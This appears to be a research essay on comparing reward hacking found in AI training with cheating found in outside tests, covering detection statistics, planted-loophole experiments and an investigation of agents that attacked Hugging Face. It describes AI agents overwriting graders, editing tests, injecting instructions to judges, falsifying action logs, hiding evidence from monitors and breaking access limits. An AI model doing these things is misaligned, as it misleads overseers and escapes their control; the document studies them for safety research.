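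Broader categories usually raise the Jaccard index, but not always. If five of ten types match and the analyst merges two of the matching ones, the index falls from 5/10 to 4/9.

A broad category such as "manipulating the judge" can hide differences between cheats against language-model graders. In the *Gaia2* experiments, an agent in training learned to overwhelm its judge with strings that looked like complex code. Anthropic reports that, in early internal use, a previous version of Mythos Preview attempted a simple prompt injection, hiding instructions to the judge in its submitted work. The judge had repeatedly rejected that work, partly because of an error in the surrounding software. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases. The style check that stopped the code-like strings might not stop a prompt injection written in ordinary English.

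How narrow the categories should be depends on what the comparison is for. Finding out whether fixing a particular training grader would prevent a cheat in evaluations requires narrow categories, but broad ones are enough to find out whether a model that tampers with graders in training also does so elsewhere.

### Estimating how many cheats nobody noticed

Evaluators can sometimes estimate their detection rate by using two methods on the same transcripts. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch on a first visit and counting how many of the animals they catch on a second are marked. If the two methods find mostly the same cheats, there are probably few left to find, but if they find mostly different ones, each method must be missing a lot.

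METR compared its two methods for detecting reward hacking, an AI monitor and a check for unusually high scores, on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found the same two cases. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one, for a total of five.

The standard capture-recapture formula multiplies the number that each method found and divides by the number that both found:

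*N* = (4 × 3) / 2 = 6

So the estimate is six cases, and METR found five, which suggests that neither method caught the sixth. By this estimate, the monitor caught about 67% of cases (4/6) and the score check caught 50% (3/6). A common adjustment for small samples lowers the estimated total to 5.7.

A sample this small can't support a precise estimate. The monitor found four cases and the score check found three. If only one case had been found by both, the formula would have given 12 instead of six. If three had, it would have given four.

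The formula also assumes that the two methods work independently, so that a cheat missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. This is doubtful, because blatant cheats tend to be easy to find by any method, while both methods can miss subtle ones. If, for example, there were 12 cheats, and both methods found the same six blatant ones and missed the six subtle ones, the formula would estimate a total of six. METR's score check also couldn't detect failed attempts with ordinary scores, so the true number of cases in the Claude comparison could easily have been more than six.

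Monitors that look for stated intentions also tend to miss episodes in which the model states none. Rogero quotes a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. Two monitors that depended on such a rationale would tend to miss the same cases among the remaining 28%, and their close agreement would make them look more thorough than they were.

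METR counts individual runs, while the overlap measures count exploit types, so missing a run matters less if the same exploit occurs often. A monitor with a 50% chance of catching each case has about a 97% chance of detecting a type that occurs in five runs, provided its errors are independent. But if the monitor can't recognise the exploit at all, it will miss that type however often it occurs.

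Capture-recapture should be used separately on each record, to estimate what the developer missed in training and what the evaluator missed in its tests. Applying it directly to the developer's list and the evaluator's list would be a mistake, because the method assumes that both are drawn from the same population. Here that would mean the same exploit types occur in training and evaluation, which is what the comparison is supposed to find out. Few matches could mean that both sides missed a lot or that the two settings produce different cheats, and the formula gives the same result in either case.

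### Corrections from ecology

*STADS* (2018) applies this kind of statistics to software testing. It treats testing as the discovery of species, where a "species" might be a bug, a vulnerability or a path through a program. Its central hypothesis is that the rare species already found carry information about those still undiscovered.

The widely used Good–Turing estimate needs only a count of how often each exploit type appears. The chance that the next case will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases so far. For example, if a developer had 1,000 cheating transcripts and five exploit types appeared once each, the chance that the next cheating transcript would contain a new type would be about 0.5%. If 200 types appeared once each, the chance would be about 20%, and the developer's list would be far from complete.

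A comparison of two lists needs to account for shared types that are missing from one or both. In *A new statistical approach for assessing similarity of species composition*, Chao, Chazdon and Shen developed estimators for these "unseen shared species". In their simulations, these estimators were considerably less biased than the classic indices when the samples missed many species.

The Jaccard index for abundance data gives common species more weight than rare ones. For cheating, let U be the fraction of cheating episodes in training that belong to shared types, and V the same fraction in evaluation. The index is UV / (U + V − UV). If U were 0.9 and V were 0.95, for illustration, the index would be 0.86. It could be this high even if only a third of all types were shared, as long as those types accounted for most of the cheating in both training and evaluation.

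The correction increases U and V to allow for shared types that one side hasn't yet seen. To correct U, an analyst looks at the shared types that appear only once in the evaluation record, since these came close to being missed. Apart from a factor that is close to 1 in large samples, the amount to add is:

(*f*₁ / 2*f*₂) × *u*₁

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of shared types that appear exactly once and exactly twice in evaluation, and *u*₁ is the fraction of training cheats that belong to the types counted in *f*₁. As an illustration, suppose *f*₁ is 4, *f*₂ is 2, *u*₁ is 0.1, and the observed U is 0.7. The correction is 4/4 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the corrected U is 0.8. The analyst corrects V in the same way, with training and evaluation swapped.

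*Cyberdiversity*, a study of tropical arthropod inventories, points out that the abundance-based index doesn't estimate the proportion of types that are shared. To estimate that proportion, the study replaces the observed counts in the ordinary Jaccard index with estimates that include unseen species, though it notes that combining several estimates can make the result more variable. It also says that surveys of spiders and similar animals use a mix of collecting methods, each aimed at part of the fauna. Evaluators' monitors also differ in which cheats they catch, so the relative frequencies of cheats in their reports may partly reflect the monitors they used.

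These corrections are hard to apply to published reports of cheating. They require the number of cases of each type, which developers rarely publish. More seriously, they estimate only what a sample missed by chance, and developers also leave things out on purpose. If a developer chose not to mention a cheat that occurred 10,000 times in training, the omission would not show up in the counts of rare types. The corrections would work much better on a company's full internal logs than on the lists that outsiders can read.

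### Matching the published exploits

The next table pairs exploits reported from training with similar ones from outside tests. Some pairs match more closely than others, and several match only under fairly broad categories.

| Type of exploit | In training | In outside tests | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the fix in a project's history | Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Getting useful data or answers from the internet | Mythos Preview, past network limits | Opus 4.8, with open access | No |
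| Deleting or altering tests | Mythos Preview | o4-mini and other models | No |
| Recovering information hidden from the model | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| Making a check always report success | OpenAI models, not named | o3 | Unknown; same developer |
| Breaking limits to finish a task (not test tampering) | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | Yes |

For test tampering, the closest match between the training logs and outside observations is a check that always reports success. Rogero reproduces reasoning that OpenAI published from its models' training, in which a model planned to "circumvent verify to always return true". This is very similar to o3 replacing METR's evaluation function with one that always reported a perfect score. But the excerpts don't identify the model, so we can't tell from them whether o3 used this trick in its own training.

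Only one pair of cases clearly involves the same model, and the two cases match only loosely. In training, Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In August, according to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In both cases, the model exceeded its limits to complete a task, but not necessarily by the same method or for the same reason.

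OpenAI and METR both reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World quotes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". That statement doesn't specify the type of exploit or whether the cheating happened in training, so it can't be matched with METR's findings about hidden tests and source code.

The table can't provide an overlap rate either, because it includes only exploits that have some counterpart. It omits published exploits with no clear match, such as Mythos Preview's notes to an imaginary reviewer in training, or crashing a server in a different way from the one the task required in outside tests.

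### Why a match doesn't prove a training cause

A cheat can occur in both training and evaluation without having carried over from one to the other. An agent may discover the same trick separately in each, as with the leaked fixes in *Maco-RL*, or it may have read about it in its pretraining text.

A match on an unusual trick is stronger evidence that training rewarded the trick than a match on an obvious one. Suppose a model rewarded for a certain cheat in training would use it in 50% of evaluations. If a similar model never rewarded for it would use it in 40%, seeing the cheat is only 1.25 times as likely if training rewarded it. If the other model would use it in just 1%, seeing the cheat is 50 times as likely. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that replacing an equality operator in both training and outside evaluations would be much stronger evidence than searching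 a project's history in both.

There is still good reason to suspect training in general. METR paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one case in which a person cheated the way models did. So an incentive and an opportunity aren't always enough to produce this behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw them do.

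Training can also cause cheating that has no match in the training logs. For example, Mythos Preview's notes to a reviewer spread to tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Similarly, a model rewarded for one kind of tampering might try another kind when an evaluation makes it possible. A comparison by narrow exploit type would then show no overlap, even though training had caused the cheating. To establish the cause, a developer would need to change what the model is rewarded for in training and see whether its behaviour in evaluations also changes.

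### When visible cheating falls

If evaluators see less cheating in a new model, the model may be cheating less or hiding it better. Suppose an evaluator detects cheating in 8% of one model's runs and 2% of its successor's. If the evaluator catches 80% of cheats in both models, the true rate has fallen from 10% to 2.5%. But if the successor is harder to monitor and the evaluator catches only 20% of its cheats, the true rate is still 10%.

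METR had specific reasons to worry that if a future model showed far fewer undesirable tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have learned to hide them. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reason about its evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation.

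A developer can also accidentally teach concealment by penalising whatever a monitor catches or by training on the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This makes a clean chain of thought less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that any of these models learned to hide their reasoning.

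A decline in harmful behavior can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's tests after its cybersecurity incidents show, though these concern attacks on outside systems rather than test tampering. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how well the results would carry over to the real world.

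A decline in visible cheating can also raise the apparent overlap. If a model learns to hide its unusual cheats but still openly uses a few well-known ones that developers have described, the evaluator's list gets shorter and a larger share of it matches the developers' descriptions. Someone looking only at that share might conclude that evaluations had become better at detecting cheats from training, when they had become worse.

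Using two detection methods can help distinguish a real fall in cheating from better hiding. In the illustration above, suppose the evaluator has two independent methods that each catch the same percentage of cheats. If the true rate has fallen and each method still catches 80%, each will find about 80% of the cheats the other finds. If the model is hiding its cheats and each method catches only 20%, that overlap will drop to about 20%. But a model that learns to write plausible code and leave its intentions out of its reasoning could evade both methods, and they might still agree on the few blatant cases that remain.

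How a developer responds to cheating also affects how much a decline in detected cases means. METR suggests that developers could fix the flaw in the scoring code that the model exploited, instead of punishing the model when a monitor catches it. The cheat then earns no reward whether or not the monitor notices it, so the model has less to gain from hiding it.

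## Experiments in which one team holds both records

Researchers can avoid the problem of selective disclosure by training a model themselves, keeping the transcripts and then testing the model. Most of these experiments use small open models and environments with a loophole that the team planted. The team knows what the cheat looks like and can train a second copy of the model without the loophole, so it can find out whether training caused the cheating it sees in tests.

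### Learning a planted cheat

In one open environment, a small model called Qwen 3 4B solves medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A function named `run_tests()` marks each answer. The prompt names the function but doesn't mention that the model can replace it by defining its own version. Before training, Qwen 3 4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of attempts. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps of RL, and by the end of the 200 training steps it was overwriting the function in nearly every attempt.

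The researchers trained the model with three different random seeds and tested the results on an evaluation set. In about 79% of attempts, the models passed only because they had overwritten the function. In another 14%, they overwrote it even though their answer was correct. The untrained model almost never cheated, and neither did copies trained on the same problems without the loophole, so the loophole in training caused the cheating. Because the evaluation contained the same loophole, the results show that the cheating persisted in testing but not whether it would carry over to a different kind of environment.

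The habit probably grew from very few cases. Each training step used a batch of 256. If those were individual attempts, a rate of 0.09% means about one cheat every four steps, or about 18 in the first 80. A reviewer who sampled transcripts early in the run could easily have missed all of them.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to do something similar with larger models. The research group, which works on open models, built about 750 coding problems with 26 exploit types. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the submitted code alters the inputs from which the grader calculates the expected outputs. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a separate secure grader also scores the code, so a gap between the two scores suggests cheating. Every problem description contains a disguised hint about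 the exploit.

EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 8B and 14B and tried many variations of RL. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from honest but buggy answers that the flawed graders accepted, so the gap overstates how much the models cheated.

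The design of the environments may explain much of the difference. In the LeetCode environment, the same trick works on every problem, so a model that finds it once can use it everywhere, whereas in EleutherAI's the trick varies and the model has to work it out from a hint. *SimHack* (2026), which presents a tool for predicting when reward hacking will begin, reports that the onset also depends on model size, learning rate, the number of attempts and the order of the prompts. Two teams could therefore train the same model for the same number of steps and disagree about whether it learns to cheat.

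### Transfer to a different exploit

When RL made little progress, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of cheating that covered 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS 20B cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS 20B was much more inclined to. The training and test sets shared no exploit types, so a narrow comparison that requires the same type in both would count none of this as overlap.

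In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer after RL. Their environment uses an arithmetic game about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It has cheated if its submission passes the test but doesn't solve the original problem. The researchers can check this exactly by doing the arithmetic, so they don't need a monitor to find cheats during training.

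Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with RL alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the models that hadn't to imitate 15,599 passing solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. About 1.2% of those solutions were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked to. After imitation and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of final test attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the team removed the cheats from the imitation data and repeated the RL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero. Searching only the RL logs would have missed the source of the cheating, which was in the imitation data.

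The earlier stage also seems to have affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so that it returned `True`. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from RL alone, changed the target number to one it could reach.

The team then tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after RL for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after the imitation stage and 17% after RL. The models had learned to tamper with tests in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval they hardcoded the answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards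 rather than one technique.

The evidence that the models changed technique is weaker than the evidence that they cheated more. On HumanEval, an AI monitor counted only hardcoding and similar shortcuts in the solution as cheating, so the reported rates can't show how often the models also tried to rewrite tests. The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

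In a further experiment, the team tested the cause directly by reducing the reward whenever Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in the arithmetic game during RL. Increasing this penalty also reduced the model's use of a different exploit in evaluation. Its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

According to Rogero, Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to reward hack drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research.

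### How cheating changes over a training run

A team with checkpoints from a whole run can also see whether a model keeps finding new cheats or uses the same ones more often. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. For each subject, the team did one main run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models not used in training judged answers to 300 test questions per subject.

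At each checkpoint, the team looked only at criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three judges rejected. With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

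The types of error hardly changed, although errors became more common later in the weak-grader runs. In 36% of 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. A list of error types from an early checkpoint would therefore have described the later errors well but greatly understated their frequency.

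This stability may not extend to coding agents. Qwen's agents found new routes to GitHub as they improved, and an agent with a command line can try far more things than a model that only writes answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also classified the grader's mistakes rather than the model's methods, and a good deal could change without showing up in their three broad categories. None of the cases involved test tampering.

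The training grader and the judges who used the rubric also missed the same problem. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete by the rubric's standards but less accurate and less concise. A team that keeps every record can still miss a problem if it uses the same criteria for training and evaluation.

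Monitors can become less reliable as training progresses. In the LeetCode environment, the researchers penalised or excluded attempts that a monitor flagged. In the runs where cheating rose sharply anyway, the monitor's accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points over training, while in the other runs it changed little. There were too few runs to tell whether the models had learned to evade the monitor, but a drop like this would make a developer's record less complete just when cheating was most common.

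### Models with more and less RL

Researchers without training logs can still compare models trained with different amounts of RL. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models before and after RL, including Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek V3 with R1. Three of its eight settings involved coding or a command line. In two of these, a programming problem came with an incorrect test, so a model could pass only by fitting its code to the error. In the third, a file that should have contained a task was empty, and the model could invent an answer to satisfy the grader.

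The model with more RL cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings, or about four times the original rate, and 43% in the others. Developers train heavily on code, so a larger increase in coding would be expected if models carry over exploits that earned rewards in training. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that RL may instead have taught a general style of reasoning that makes loopholes easier to find. They couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't have the training environments and transcripts. Some models were also too weak before RL to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

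Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples, and trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model. On multi-step tasks that had both an honest solution and shortcuts, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models trained with more emphasis on RL also cheated more. OpenAI's GPT-4o cheated 0.9% of the time and its o3 11.8%. Tampering was o3's most common type of cheating.

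Thaman describes the DeepSeek comparison as observational because the two models' training differed in other ways. The sample was also small, with ten instances in each family of six-step tasks. One case in a family's 60 steps would be a rate of about 1.7%, but the published rates for V3 in individual families are 0.4% to 0.8%, so they can't come from simply counting cases in those steps. The large gap between the models is more reliable than the exact rates.

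The two studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. For DeepSeek, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a 56% increase, while Thaman's rates differ by a factor of 23. The gap may be partly because they tested different RL-trained models, R1 and R1-Zero. It may also be because a ratio becomes very large when the starting rate is close to zero. V3 rarely cheated on Thaman's tasks, which it could do honestly, and it probably had a higher starting rate in settings that were impossible or openly rewarded misbehaviour.

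An evaluator's choice of environment can have an effect of similar size. When Thaman hardened the environment with changes such as restricting file access and checking intermediate steps, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed about as many tasks as before.

### Whether RL made o3 favour its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four checkpoints from a real frontier training run. Most outside researchers don't have such checkpoints. The RL run aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. The team wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted something else.

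Ordinary tests can't easily reveal this, because a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like a helpful one whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The team therefore changed the model's beliefs and watched whether its behaviour changed:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another.
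2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents gave both the grader's and the users' preferences because a model given only the grader's might reasonably infer that users wanted the same. The team didn't put the preferences in the prompt because, as OpenAI explains, models can be suspicious of claims in prompts.

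If *R*₁ is the rate of the first style when the grader prefers it, and *R*₂ is its rate when users prefer it, the measure is:

Δ = ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂))

A value of zero means swapping the preferences made no difference, and a positive value means the model followed the grader's preference. The team used this log-odds scale because a plain difference in rates has little room to grow when a style is already very common or very rare.

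They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint to cover three styles and conflicts among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, Δ increased during RL whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

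The result was more striking in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. When the documents described leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded completing tasks, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When these preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The formula gives a Δ of about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

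Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research trained them with RL on coding tasks. In conflicts over one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to tamper. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a single cheat. But the researchers compared them with the original models, not with copies trained on the same tasks with protected tests, so RL alone might account for part of the increase.

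These results are closer to frontier training than the small-model experiments are, but they come from a single RL run and mostly short tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so if another model showed no effect, researchers couldn't be sure whether the model or the method was the reason. The team measured how checkpoints behaved in tests and didn't publish a list of the exploits that o3 used in training, so nobody can match the results with METR's findings about o3.

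The model may not clearly distinguish training from evaluation either. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused RL, some of the model's reasoning was so elaborate that researchers had trouble telling whether the model identified its setting as training. A model that pays attention to signs of a grader could behave the same way in any setting that seems to have one.

### How an auditor's information changes the result

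Evaluators also differ in what they know about a model before they test it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026, *Audit tools of the trade*) measured how much this matters using Petri, an automated auditing tool. Petri's auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools. The target model responds, and a judge model scores its behaviour from 1 to 10.

The team used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. Each auditor had 60 turns, and three judge models scored every audit. Some auditors received only the standard instructions and a description of the behaviour. Others could also read an open-source codebase to make their scenarios more realistic. A third group received transcripts of the target on ImpossibleBench, the benchmark with contradictory tests, and the abstract of its paper. The table shows the average reward hacking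 score for each combination, nearly always from 20 audits.

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The target models were the same in every column. Grok 4.5 appears to reward hack flagrantly in the audits with transcripts but hardly ever in the audits with the codebase. In the statistical model that combines all four pairs, the transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 25, and the codebase cut them to roughly a quarter.

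To check whether the auditors had learned the target's weaknesses from its past behaviour, Slater and colleagues ran the audits again with the abstract but no transcripts. Scores rose almost as much, though the transcripts still seemed to add a little, especially for Grok 4.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from the abstract's short description of how to create an opportunity to cheat.

Even that effect depended on the setup. The team repeated the audits with scenarios from an Anthropic study, which described reward hacking differently. Transcripts no longer raised the scores given by the team's own judges, but access to codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. With the Anthropic study's judges, neither effect was statistically significant. For sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, the team found no consistent effect of either resource.

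Slater and colleagues don't know why the codebase lowered the scores. It may have tied auditors to ordinary scenarios with fewer chances to cheat, in which case the low scores understate what the models would do. Or the targets may have behaved better because the scenarios seemed more real. If so, the low scores may be closer to their behaviour in ordinary use.

The audits measure how much cheating an auditor can provoke, not how often a model cheats in normal work. The judges were language models that agreed only moderately, and the team didn't compare their scores with human judgements. The transcripts came from a benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how much training logs would help an auditor. It does suggest that a developer could make outside tests much more sensitive just by describing an exploit clearly, which would raise the apparent overlap.

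### What planted loopholes can't show

The training experiments show that rewarding a cheat can cause cheating in later tests, sometimes by another method. How easily this happened varied between experiments, and the choice of model doesn't fully explain the differences. Qwen 3 4B cheated in 79% of test attempts in the LeetCode environment, but in the arithmetic game its cheating rate stayed below 20% during RL, even after it had been trained to imitate data that contained cheats.

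Neither figure is an estimate for a frontier model. In the LeetCode environment, every problem has the loophole, and the trick always works. In a frontier training run, a given flaw may affect only a small share of the environments. If one task in 20 had a loophole, the cheat would earn rewards less often, and the model would learn to solve problems honestly on the other 19. But a frontier run is far longer than 200 steps, so a model has much more time to discover a rare flaw and learn when to use it.

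Small models also can't carry out some of the cheats that matter most. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 4B missed many types of exploit, and the cheats in the arithmetic game take only one turn. Replacing PyTorch's equality operator, as o3 did, requires understanding the grader's code in detail. A small model that never tries such a trick may be unable to think of it.

Most of these experiments also leave out the safety training that developers give their released models. That training could remove a cheat before an outside evaluator sees the model, or remove it only in situations that resemble the training. The experiments with penalties come closest to testing this, but they penalise a cheat that the researchers already know about.

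The biggest difference between these experiments and frontier training is that the team knows where the loopholes are because it planted them. It can therefore count the cheats, whereas a developer with thousands of environments has to find flaws that nobody intended. The experiments can measure how cheating transfers from training to tests, but they can't provide the disclosure and detection rates needed to correct a comparison of published lists.

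## What outsiders found when they were given internal records

Someone has to read a company's records to learn which cheats its model discovered in training, because experiments with planted loopholes can't show this. Since 2025, developers have let METR and a few collaborators see hidden reasoning, transcripts from a serious incident, unredacted risk reports and internal monitoring systems. Each case gives some evidence about cheating and about what a developer is willing to show outsiders.

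### A classifier run on o3's hidden reasoning

In its 2025 evaluation of o3, METR could see the model's actions and output but not its chain of thought. OpenAI therefore ran METR's classifier on 2,752 past queries and returned the 15 that scored highest, plus 10 chosen at random. The classifier was a language model that read the task instructions, o3's chain of thought and its output, then estimated how likely they were to contain reward hacking.

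METR read the flagged cases by hand and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking. In every chain of thought it examined, the reasoning closely matched what o3 had described in its output. The reasoning was terse and often in incomplete sentences, but people could still follow it.

The pilot was a better test of whether high scores were correct than of whether the classifier missed anything. METR doesn't report separate results for the ten random cases, and ten would be too few to show how often the classifier missed reward hacking. If it had done so in 5% of the other 2,737 queries, or about 137, there would still be a 60% chance that none of those were among the ten.

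The pilot used METR's queries because its purpose was to check METR's findings. METR already had the tasks and outputs, so OpenAI only had to reveal a little reasoning. Sharing attempts from training would also have exposed OpenAI's tasks and possibly its graders. METR recommends the method partly because it lets a developer offer some outside assurance with little risk to its intellectual property. But because the pilot didn't include training attempts, it couldn't show where o3 had learned to cheat.

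### Six days inside OpenAI

Outsiders saw far more after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must use a known vulnerability in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% can't be done as intended, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model.

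Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

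About 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board on a service that supplied them with software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR believes that most activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began was research into test tampering. The agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack, interfere with the scorer and alter the records of their own actions.

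Almost none of this was necessary. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce correct flags for the whole benchmark without exploiting anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check how they got the flags, which OpenAI's version didn't do. The agents spent days trying to fool this nonexistent check, and some looked for clues about it on Hugging Face.

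The agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought. METR suggests that RL may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. They could also have learned this from the benchmark's paper. Training logs might show which explanation is right, but the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

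### How the choice of transcripts changed the findings

During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were complete, they tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to their authors. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could initially trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

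OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to a particular action and about six more to a likely author.

On this third visit, they learned that agents had falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries. Every falsification they found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsifications, so a better search may have contributed as much to the discovery as the extra transcripts did. A report published after the second visit would probably have left the falsifications out.

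The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Sol made mistakes that took them some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

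Sol was an awkward choice of reader because other copies of it had taken part in the attack, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie. The count of agents on the board depends mainly on a text search, so it is more reliable than Sol's judgements about what those agents wanted.

### METR's account and OpenAI's

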